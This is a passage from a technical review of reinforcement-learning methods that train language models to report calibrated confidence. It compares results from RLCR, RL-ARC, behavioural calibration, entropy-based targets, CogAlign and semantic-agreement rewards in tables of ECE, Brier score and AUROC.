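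### A second confidence, for the reasoning

In RL-ARC, the model answers, writes a short analysis and then gives two numbers. One is its confidence that its reasoning is sound (r), the other its confidence that the answer is right (q). The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

- for a correct answer, 0.4 × (q − r)²
- for a wrong answer, 0.15 × r²

Suppose the model outputs a confidence of 0.9 in its answer and 0.6 in its reasoning. RLCR would give a reward of 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. RL-ARC subtracts 0.036 in the first case and 0.054 in the second, which leaves 0.954 and −0.864. The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Training doesn't grade the reasoning itself, so the only feedback on r, the confidence in the reasoning, comes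 from whether the answer was right.

The extra terms make the reward slightly improper. If the true chance of being right is 0.5, a model's expected reward is highest when it states about 0.47 for the answer and 0.34 for the reasoning. The extra terms always lower the best confidence to state for the answer, but by less than 0.03.

### The re-run of RLCR

Lee and Lee trained on 30,000 problems with eight responses to each, while Damani and colleagues used 15,000 problems with 32 responses to each. Lee and Lee's six unseen test sets are StrategyQA, HotpotQA, GPQA, SimpleQA, NQ-Open and TriviaQA, and the table gives averages over all six. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

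| Base model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness-only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness-only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
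| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | None | 46.0% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Llama-8B | Correctness-only | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama-8B | RLCR | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The lower calibration error is reproducible. RLCR more than halved ECE on unseen datasets for Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it substantially for the other two models. The averages are not directly comparable with those of Damani and colleagues, because they tested on CommonsenseQA instead of StrategyQA and NQ-Open, but the two studies share four datasets. On those four, the re-run of RLCR with Qwen2.5-7B has an average ECE of 0.24, almost the same as the original 0.23.

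Discrimination was weaker in the re-run. AUROC averaged 0.54 on the same four datasets, compared with 0.59 originally, and was 0.56 instead of 0.67 on TriviaQA. It was also lower in mathematics, the training domain, averaging 0.58 instead of 0.67 across Big-Math, GSM8K and MATH-500. The re-run model had therefore learned less about telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and had less to transfer to other domains.

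The difference probably comes from the training rather than the testing, because when Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested the original maths-trained RLCR model themselves, they found an AUROC of 0.62 on unseen datasets, close to the published 0.60. Smaller groups of responses may be one cause, since eight responses to a problem give fewer different confidences to compare than 32.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested how much RLCR helps set the overall level of confidence. They fitted a simple rescaling of each model's confidences to 1,000 graded mathematics answers and applied it unchanged to the unseen datasets. Both the RLCR model and the correctness-only model then had an ECE of 0.257. On this measure, rescaling after ordinary training transfers to new subjects as well as a confidence reward does. RLCR's remaining advantage was in ranking, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.52.

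With Qwen3-8B, even the ranking is harder to attribute to RLCR. The untrained model already had an AUROC of 0.65 on Lee and Lee's unseen datasets, and RLCR raised it by only 0.01. In Wang and colleagues' maths-trained run with the same model, AUROC on eight unseen datasets also rose only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69, while ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Correctness-only training lowered AUROC to 0.55 in Lee and Lee's experiment, so RLCR mainly helped discrimination there by avoiding that loss.

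### What RL-ARC changes

RL-ARC had lower ECE than RLCR on unseen domains with every base model, and it recovered some of the accuracy RLCR had lost. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the improvement in ECE seems to come only from lower overall confidence. The table compares each method with a constant confidence chosen to fit its results, 0.63 for RLCR and 0.56 for RL-ARC.

| Test set | Correct, RL-ARC | ECE, RLCR | ECE, always 0.63 | ECE, RL-ARC | ECE, always 0.56 |
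|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| HotpotQA | 48% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| NQ-Open | 49% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| StrategyQA | 74% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Assuming a single fixed confidence for each method reproduces its calibration errors on all six datasets to within 0.04. The models' actual confidences varied, and Lee and Lee's histograms show that RL-ARC spreads them more widely than RLCR. But the average confidence hardly changed between a dataset where the model was right 13% of the time and one where it was right 74% of the time. RL-ARC's lower average, about 0.56 compared with 0.63 for RLCR, reduced the error on the datasets where RLCR was overconfident but doubled it on StrategyQA, the easiest of the six.

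To test this kind of explanation, Lee and Lee shuffled RL-ARC's confidences among the questions, which keeps the same set of numbers but breaks their connection with the answers. Unseen ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. They conclude that a flatter spread of confidences cannot account for the whole gain. The control does show that the confidences carry some information. But widely spread confidences do worse than a constant when they are assigned at random, so the shuffled confidences are easy to beat. Always stating 0.56 would have given a Brier score of 0.26, the same as RL-ARC's unshuffled confidences.

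RL-ARC worked best with Qwen3-8B. AUROC rose to 0.69, and the Brier score of 0.23 is the only one in the table of averages that beats the best constant confidence, which would score 0.25. The model was also more confident on the dataset where it was more accurate. Its average confidence was at most 0.46 on SimpleQA and at least 0.68 on StrategyQA, a difference of at least 0.22, while accuracy differed by 0.60. The distilled Llama had the largest improvement in average ECE, from 0.28 to 0.19, but its ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.28 on SimpleQA and rose from 0.23 to 0.29 on TriviaQA.

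Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on mathematics, science and factual questions. On unseen datasets, ECE averaged 0.20 for RLCR and 0.16 for RL-ARC, and AUROC averaged 0.57 for both, as after training on mathematics. ECE again got worse on the easiest dataset, GSM8K, rising from 0.08 to 0.15. Discrimination was again weaker than first reported. On the five datasets shared with the original HotpotQA experiment, RLCR's AUROC averaged 0.57, compared with 0.67 in the original. The re-run model solved only 66% of GSM8K problems, compared with 86% for the original model, so the training may simply have gone less well.

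### Which penalty does the work

Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with each of the two penalties alone to separate their effects. The results are averages over the six unseen datasets.

| Extra penalty | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RLCR) | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| On correct answers only | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| On wrong answers only | 47.1% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
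| Both (RL-ARC) | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The whole gain in calibration comes from the penalty on wrong answers, even though that penalty does not itself involve the answer's confidence. A model maximises the reward by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning and, as under RLCR, its true chance of success for its answer. Any effect on the answer's confidence must therefore come from how the model writes. The prompt lists the reasoning confidence first, and a model that has just written a low number may tend to write another. If so, RL-ARC's better ECE comes from a general tendency to state lower confidence rather than from any ability to detect flawed reasoning.

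The size of the gain also depends on the weights, in a way that is hard to explain. With weights of 0.3 for correct answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, unseen ECE was 0.20, no better than RLCR. Weights of 0.4 and 0.15 lowered it to 0.16, but weights of 0.08 and 0.6 gave 0.19. A difference of 0.04 may therefore be partly luck in a single run. However, RL-ARC beat RLCR with all three base models and both training sets, so some of the improvement in the level is probably real.

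### A reward averaged over thresholds

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiayun Wu and colleagues, starts with the decision of whether to answer. A user sets a threshold t, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least t, and otherwise say it doesn't know. To encourage this, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's chance of being right is above 0.75.

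Wu and colleagues first wrote a random threshold into each training prompt, but the model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced this failure and traced it mainly to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within the group, which usually removes the effect of the penalty's size.

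The second approach removes the threshold from the prompt. The model states a confidence q, and a fixed rule outside the model accepts the answer if q is at least the threshold t. The reward is averaged over all thresholds. For this step, Wu and colleagues rescale the reward to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which does not change the best decision at any threshold.

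If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule accepts the answer at a share q of them. At the remaining thresholds the model collects the payment for declining, which adds q − q² to the average. The total is

- for a right answer, q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²
- for a wrong answer, −q + (q − q²) = −q²

These rewards are identical to RLCR's. At a stated confidence of 0.7, both give 0.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one. The derivation shows that the squared penalty suits a user whose threshold could be anything. It also produces rewards for other users. For example, giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a logarithmic score, scaled so that a wrong answer can never receive more than zero. This removes the plain logarithmic reward's incentive to make deliberate mistakes.

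### A small maths-trained model on SimpleQA

Wu and colleagues used PPO with the squared penalty to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 competition problems. On a 2024 maths competition, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.96 and calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.03. They measured the error with smooth ECE, which replaces the bins of ordinary ECE with a moving average over nearby confidences.

They then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training and compared it with larger, mostly commercial models that were only prompted to state their confidence. The larger models all date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

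| Model | Correct | Smooth ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, squared penalty | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

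Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that the small model's calibration error is on par with that of frontier models including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is true of Gemini, but Grok's error was a third lower. Matching Gemini is also weak evidence of good calibration. A model that was right 54.5% of the time and always reported 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.455, so Gemini's 0.451 suggests that it reported nearly 100% confidence in every answer.

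The small model's calibration error is also still high in absolute terms. At an accuracy of 5.8%, a smooth ECE of 0.46 implies an average confidence of about 0.5, down from roughly 0.88 before training. On questions this hard, almost any reduction in confidence would have improved calibration. Always stating zero confidence would have reduced the error to 0.06, and even always stating 0.52 would have given a Brier score of 0.27, better than the trained model's 0.34. A general drop in confidence is therefore enough to explain the better calibration.

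It does not explain the rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, which is much larger than any gain on SimpleQA from maths-trained RLCR. Another published measure shows what this rise means for the model's confidence. Wu and colleagues compare the ratio of right to wrong accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the same ratio when the model answers everything. Because an answer is accepted at a share of thresholds equal to its confidence, the result depends only on how the model's average confidence in right answers compares with that in wrong ones. Before training, average confidence was about 7% higher in right answers than in wrong ones. Afterwards it was about 50% higher, or roughly 0.75 compared with 0.5.

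So the model's confidence became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was still far too high. Filtering answers by confidence would help only modestly. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for RLCR, keeping the more confident half would raise the share of right answers from 6% to about 9%, and keeping only the most confident tenth would raise it to about 16%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration as a skill independent of factual knowledge. The discrimination result supports a weaker version of this claim, and it comes from one model and one unseen dataset. They point out that judging its own answers is hardest for a model with accuracy near 50% and easier for a very weak model, which may recognise the few famous facts it gets right. By that argument, SimpleQA was an easier test for the small model than for GPT-5, Gemini or Grok.

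PPO offers another confidence estimate without extra training. It uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a response will earn. After correctness-only training, this prediction is an estimate of the chance that the response is right. On a very hard mathematics test, the critic had a smooth ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for stated confidence. This calibration did not transfer to SimpleQA, where the critic's smooth ECE was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for stated confidence. The critic could still rank SimpleQA answers by how likely they were to be right, with an AUROC of 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 for stated confidence.

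### Behavioural calibration in other groups' hands

Lee and Lee included behavioural calibration as a baseline, and it did poorly. They seem to have used a different version, in which the model states a confidence for each step and training combines these confidences into one number for the whole response.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this baseline's AUROC on unseen datasets averaged 0.51 and was exactly 0.50 on four of the six, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Its errors on most datasets, in mathematics and elsewhere, are close to those of a model that always states 0.70. On SimpleQA, for example, such a model with the same accuracy would have an ECE of 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.44, which match the published figures. Yet the baseline's average unseen ECE was 0.22, only 0.02 worse than RLCR's. A difference of a few hundredths in ECE between methods on these datasets is therefore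 weak evidence that one has better self-knowledge.

With Qwen3-8B, the baseline could distinguish correct from incorrect answers in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.71. On the unseen datasets, its AUROC was 0.60, below the untrained model's 0.65, and its ECE was 0.31, only slightly better than the untrained model's 0.34. On SimpleQA, ECE barely changed, from 0.62 before training to 0.61 after. These findings do not refute the result of Wu and colleagues, who tested the version with a single confidence and trained it with PPO instead of GRPO.

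Combining step confidences may itself transfer badly. One version of the training that Wu and colleagues describe multiplies them. Ten steps at 0.8 each give a long solution a confidence of 0.11, but a factual answer with a single step at 0.8 stays at 0.8. A model that has learned suitable step confidences for long solutions would then be overconfident on short answers.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach re-ran the version that gives extra weight to extreme thresholds, using Qwen2.5-7B and a single stated confidence. After mathematics training, a user willing to accept 5% errors could keep 11.6% of the model's answers on unseen datasets, compared with 4.9% for RLCR. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, the error rate among kept answers was only slightly lower than RLCR's, at 37.6% compared with 38.7%. After HotpotQA training the gap in this average was larger, at 30.5% compared with 36.6%, but the model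 also answered more of the unseen questions correctly than RLCR did (63.4% compared with 56.2%). Much of the larger gap therefore comes from better answers, not from confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

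## Rewarding agreement with sampled uncertainty instead of correctness

The rewards described so far compare a stated confidence with a single right-or-wrong outcome. If the model would get a question right six times in ten, the outcome used in training is still 1 or 0, never 0.6. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) replaced that outcome with a graded target based on how much the model's answers to the same question vary. After training on factual questions with this target, the model was very well calibrated on grade-school mathematics, while the same model trained on right-or-wrong labels was not.

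### Turning the spread of answers into a probability

The model first answers each training question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Jenane and colleagues measure the spread of meanings using von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum information theory that Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) applied to sampled answers in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*.

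For n answers, the calculation starts from an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers λ that are never negative and add up to 1. There is roughly one large eigenvalue for each distinct meaning among the answers. The entropy is

S = −Σ λ log λ

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 if the answers are identical, 0.69 if they have nothing in common, and 0.33 if their similarity is 0.8. Semantic entropy, an older measure, groups answers by meaning, so it would give the last pair either 0 or 0.69.

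The raw entropy is not a probability, and its size depends on how similarity is defined. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) reuses the measure and computes similarity as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two embeddings. It sets γ to 1, while Walha and colleagues used 100 in one experiment. Two answers with a squared distance of 0.2 have a similarity of 0.82 when γ is 1 and practically 0 when γ is 100.

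Jenane and colleagues therefore convert the entropy with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to graded examples:

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(A·S + B))

They choose the constants A and B to fit the curve to held-out questions on which they know whether the model was right. The conversion changes the scale but not the ranking of the questions. If A = 2 and B = −2, for example, an entropy of 0 becomes a 12% chance of error, and an entropy of 1.39 (four entirely different answers) becomes 69%.

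Correctness affects the target only through A and B, and the rest comes from the model's own variability. All answers to a question share the same target, so if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, training teaches it to be confident in that answer.

### The comparison with a Brier reward

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers each question before training, and the answers then stay fixed, as in Rewarding Doubt. During training it sees a question with its answer, writes one or two sentences on why the answer might be right or wrong, and states the probability u that it is wrong. (The stated confidence is 1 − u.) GRPO then applies one of two rewards:

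- entropy target: 1 − max(0.05, |u − target|)
- Brier: 1 − (u − 1[wrong])²

Training used 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. Another 2,000 questions served as the in-domain test, and GSM8K served as the unseen-domain test. At test time, the trained model needs only the short reflection and the number, not repeated sampling.

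| Method | Factual ECE | Factual AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The fairest baseline is the untrained model with the reflection prompt, because both trained models use the same prompt. Compared with this baseline, the Brier reward more than halved ECE on factual questions but raised it on GSM8K from 0.223 to 0.333. The entropy target lowered ECE on GSM8K to 0.032.

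Discrimination was almost the same under the two rewards. Both raised AUROC by at least 0.15 on factual questions but by less than 0.05 on GSM8K. The graded target therefore greatly changed the level of confidence on mathematics but barely affected the ranking. For comparison, RLCR trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.74 on GSM8K, though its model wrote full solutions.

### Better target or lucky level?

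There is a good argument that a graded target might transfer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues report in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models (models before instruction tuning) are well calibrated on open-ended questions when their confidence is read from the meanings of sampled answers, even though no one trains them for this. If the spread of a model's answers tracks its errors in many subjects, a model that has learned to predict its own spread could apply that skill to mathematics. Training on right-or-wrong labels for trivia might instead teach a model which kinds of trivia are hard.

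The GSM8K result is weak evidence for this argument, since a model that always stated the same confidence, at the right level, would also have had a very low ECE. If the model had learned to predict the spread of its mathematical answers, one might expect it to rank them better than the Brier-trained model did. Jenane and colleagues report how well stated uncertainty follows the target only for factual questions, where the rank correlation was 0.67 for the entropy target and 0.52 for the Brier reward. The same correlation for GSM8K would test the argument much more directly.

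How hard it was to get the confidence level right on GSM8K depends on the model's accuracy there, which the paper doesn't report. Accuracy may have been well below the usual figure for this model, because the answer prompt allowed only one or two sentences of reasoning. If the untrained model was nearly certain of everything, as such models usually are, its ECEs of 0.42 on the factual questions and 0.32 on GSM8K imply that its accuracy was only about 0.10 higher on GSM8K. A model that kept its confidence level from training would then have had an ECE of about 0.10 on GSM8K, and a modest shift in the right direction would account for the rest of the improvement.

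If accuracy was instead close to the 86% that RLCR's model reached with full solutions, the result would be far more impressive. Overconfidence could explain at most 0.14 of the ECE, so the Brier-trained model would have to have been very underconfident, and the entropy-trained model would have to have raised its confidence to about the right level for a much easier dataset. Accuracy that high seems less likely, because the untrained model would also have needed very low confidence in its math answers.

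Neither reading explains why the Brier reward did so badly. One possible cause is that GRPO often divides rewards by their spread within the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident when they learn probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes. In a simulation with a logarithmic reward, the model trained with the division stated the highest available probability whenever the true one was above 0.5, and the lowest whenever it was below. ECE was 0.24 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

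The same thing happens with a squared penalty. When the confidences in a group are close together, differences in reward are nearly proportional to differences in confidence, and the division removes the constant of proportionality. A right answer then raises confidence as much as a wrong answer lowers it, whatever the current confidence is. On questions the model answers correctly 60% of the time, increases outnumber decreases, so confidence drifts towards 1 instead of settling at 0.6. A graded target avoids this because a question with a target of 0.4 moves the stated uncertainty towards 0.4 from either side.

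Jenane and colleagues describe their GRPO rewards as group-normalized, which usually includes the division, so their Brier model may have suffered from this bias. Its in-domain ECE of 0.157 is suspiciously high compared with the 0.023 that Rewarding Doubt reached on TriviaQA, though Rewarding Doubt used PPO and a different base model. On GSM8K, the Brier model's ECE was about 0.33, which is what a model would get if it had drifted to near-certainty and got a third of the answers wrong.

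The two rewards also measure error differently. One uses the absolute error, with no extra credit for getting closer than 0.05, and the other uses the squared error. Tan and colleagues point out that rewards based on an absolute difference need not be proper. This is harmless when the target is known, but a model that can't tell apart questions with different targets does best by stating their median instead of their mean. For three such questions with targets of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the best answer is 0.1, although the average chance of error is 0.3. Tan and colleagues also found that changing the shape of a reward tends to raise or lower confidence, even among proper rewards. Some of the gap on GSM8K could therefore come from this difference in formula.

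Testing a Brier run without the division on datasets as far apart in difficulty as SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA would distinguish between most of these explanations. The experiment used one base model and one unseen dataset, so it shows that a graded target can give good calibration in a new subject, but not that it usually will.

### CogAlign and its simpler variants

A second method with a graded target allows a cleaner comparison, because its authors trained with PPO throughout. Li, He and colleagues (not the group behind ConfTuner) presented CogAlign in *From Sampling to Cognition* at the AAAI conference in 2026. For each question they sample ten answers and find the share that is right. They then adjust this share for how the wrong answers are distributed:

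- If some answers are right, the target rises when the wrong ones are scattered, by up to a quarter of the distance to 1. With six right answers and four different wrong ones, it is 0.66 instead of 0.6.
- If no answer is right, the target is 0.25 when all ten agree on the same wrong answer and 0 when all ten differ.

The first adjustment is sound because when the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer is usually the model's most likely one, so a model that gives its most likely answer will be right more than 60% of the time. The second makes the target a worse estimate of correctness, since a model that matched it would state a confidence of 0.25 for answers that are always wrong. Li and colleagues want the confidence to reflect how firmly the model holds a belief, which is not the same as its chance of being right.

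The reward is 1 minus twice the distance between the stated confidence and the target, plus 0.25 for a correct answer. Training used TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA. The four unseen datasets were ScienceQA (school science), SportQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge (harder science questions from school exams). The table gives averages over these four datasets for CogAlign, Rewarding Doubt, and two CogAlign variants with simpler targets.

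| Training target | Llama-3-8B ECE | Llama-3-8B AUROC | Mistral-7B ECE | Mistral-7B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.275 | 0.56 | 0.234 | 0.57 |
| Right or wrong (Rewarding Doubt) | 0.095 | 0.65 | 0.095 | 0.65 |
| Share of samples right | 0.089 | 0.64 | 0.106 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.091 | 0.64 | 0.112 | 0.64 |
| Adjusted share (CogAlign) | 0.066 | 0.65 | 0.061 | 0.69 |

On average, training on the share of right samples tied with training on right-or-wrong labels, which suggests that graded targets don't transfer better simply because they are graded. The entropy variant, the closest to the method of Jenane and colleagues, did no better. Only the adjusted share had a clearly lower ECE, and with Mistral it also ranked answers better. The comparison is imperfect because Rewarding Doubt, which uses right-or-wrong labels, also has a logarithmic reward and no bonus for correctness.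 SportQA also has a large effect on the averages. Llama trained on the share of right samples answered 51% of those questions correctly, compared with 65% for Rewarding Doubt, and its ECE there was 0.213, compared with 0.075.

CogAlign's low ECE is also weak evidence that its confidence level adapts to new domains. Its accuracy ranged from 59% to 79% on the unseen datasets and was about 70% on the training domains with both base models. Always stating that training accuracy as the confidence would have given an average ECE of 0.066 with Llama and 0.059 with Mistral, practically the same as CogAlign's. The AUROC gains over the untrained models, 0.09 and 0.12, are better evidence of transfer, but Rewarding Doubt also achieved most of these gains.

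Li and colleagues also compared the model's average confidence on two kinds of question: those it always answered correctly, and those where its answers were all wrong and varied. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap was 3.7 for CogAlign and 0.6 for Rewarding Doubt. This test favours CogAlign, whose target is lowest for the second kind of question. Rewarding Doubt's average confidence of 3.8 on questions it always answered correctly is hard to reconcile with its good in-domain ECE.

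### Changing the answers instead of the number

Yu and colleagues use a semantic-level reward to train a model so that its answers agree with each other when they are right and disagree when they are wrong. Instead of relying on a confidence the model states, a user samples 16 answers and takes their agreement, measured by semantic entropy, as the confidence.

During training, the model answers each question eight times, and a judge model decides which answers mean the same. A right answer's score is the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer's score is the share that disagree. The reward is this score times a weight that starts at 0.8, plus the usual one point if the answer is right. Suppose five answers are right, two share one mistake and one makes another. Each right answer earns 1 + 0.8 × 4/7 = 1.46, each answer with the shared mistake earns 0.69, and the one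 with the lone mistake earns 0.80. The model therefore learns to give the right answer and, when it can't, to vary its wrong answers rather than repeat one.

Without the point for correctness, the reward can favor wrong answers. If one answer is right and the other seven are wrong in seven different ways, the right answer scores 0 and each wrong one scores 1. The correctness point fixes this only while the weight is below 1. In the main experiments, the weight passes 1 halfway through training and eventually reaches 1.2. Once it passes 1, a lone right answer again earns less than wrong ones that all differ. Yu and colleagues rely on such cases being common mainly early in training.

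They trained on the same HotpotQA questions as in their test of Rewarding Doubt. The table gives averages over TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open, with confidence read from 16 samples in every column.

| Base model | ECE, untrained | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, semantic reward | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, correctness-only | AUROC, semantic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
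| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The semantic reward improved level and discrimination with all five models, though the largest model's AUROC rose only slightly. The gain in discrimination doesn't depend on the judge model. When Yu and colleagues measured agreement by the words that answers share, the average AUROC over all four datasets still rose from 0.72 to 0.80 with Llama and from 0.76 to 0.84 with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.67 to 0.69 with Mistral.

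Sampling's advantage over a confidence that the model states once is mostly in discrimination. Rewarding Doubt had practically the same ECE on unseen data with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, but a lower AUROC with all three smaller models. Sampling takes more compute at test time because each question requires 16 answers and up to 120 comparisons between them.

RLCR looked much worse in this comparison, but it faced an extra shift because Yu and colleagues trained it with HotpotQA's paragraphs, some removed at random, and tested it without any. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, every method had the paragraphs at test time. On two unseen datasets that also require combining facts from several paragraphs, RLCR's average ECE was 0.090, slightly better than the semantic reward's 0.098. The semantic reward still ranked answers better (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.73), but correctness-only training with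 sampled agreement also reached 0.79.

Jenane and colleagues used the untrained Qwen2.5-7B in the table, so its results bear on whether one Platt curve can work for several domains. Its sampled agreement had an ECE of 0.19 on TriviaQA and 0.29 on MS MARCO, mostly from overconfidence. A single correction would reduce both errors, but it could remove both only if the model's answers were also more varied on MS MARCO by the right amount. Even among short factual questions, the same spread of answers can come with different error rates.

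## Does reasoning about confidence help calibration transfer?

Damani and colleagues offer three explanations for why RLCR's calibration transfers better than a separately trained classifier's. First, the model analyzes its uncertainty in writing before it states a confidence. Second, its answers keep improving during training, so the correct confidence keeps changing. Third, the same network both solves the question and judges the answer. They tested only the first explanation directly. The evidence for the other two comes from comparisons they made for other reasons.

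### Leaving out the analysis at test time

Damani and colleagues tested the two Qwen2.5-7B models trained on HotpotQA, one with RLCR and one for correctness only, each with and without an uncertainty analysis. They removed the analysis from the RLCR model by telling it to write only its reasoning, answer and confidence, and added one to the correctness-only model by giving it RLCR's prompt. Token counts are averages per response.

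| Model | HotpotQA ECE | Unseen ECE | HotpotQA Brier score | Unseen Brier score | HotpotQA accuracy | Unseen accuracy | HotpotQA tokens | Unseen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 62.1% | 56.2% | 249 | 300 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 61.7% | 56.5% | 113 | 179 |
| Correctness-only, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 62.3% | 52.6% | 224 | 221 |
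| Correctness-only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 63.0% | 53.9% | 92 | 142 |

The experiment combined each reward with each prompt, so it can separate their effects. On the unseen datasets, the confidence reward lowered ECE by 0.18 when both models wrote an analysis and by 0.20 when neither did. Writing an analysis lowered ECE by only 0.05 after RLCR and by 0.07 after correctness-only training. Some of that 0.07 may come from the different confidence scales, since one prompt asked for a number from 0 to 1 and the other for a number from 0 to 100.

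The analysis matters more when judged by the Brier score, where lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.56 would score 0.25 on the unseen datasets. RLCR scores 0.21 with its analysis and 0.26 without it, so it needs those extra 121 tokens to beat a constant confidence. Damani and colleagues don't report AUROC for this test. If the calibration error grew in proportion on every dataset, it would account for about 0.03 of the 0.05 rise in Brier score, which suggests that the ranking of answers also got a little worse without the analysis.

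The analysis more than doubled response length on HotpotQA and increased it by about two-thirds on the unseen datasets. As expected, it barely changed accuracy, because it comes after the answer.

### Training without an analysis

Both RLCR rows use the same trained weights. A format reward pushed the model to write an analysis in every response, so the test measures the effect of removing a step the model has learned to rely on. A model trained without analyses might do better than 0.26, because it would have learned to state a confidence straight after the answer. It might also do worse, if writing analyses taught the RLCR model to detect when its answers are uncertain.

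A model doesn't need to write an analysis to become calibrated in its training domain. In a toy task where a model guesses the next draw from an unknown distribution, Damani and colleagues left the analysis out of training for simplicity, and RLCR still reached an ECE of 0.02. Rewarding Doubt trained Llama to write only a confidence number after its answer, with excellent results on TriviaQA and partial transfer to multiple choice.

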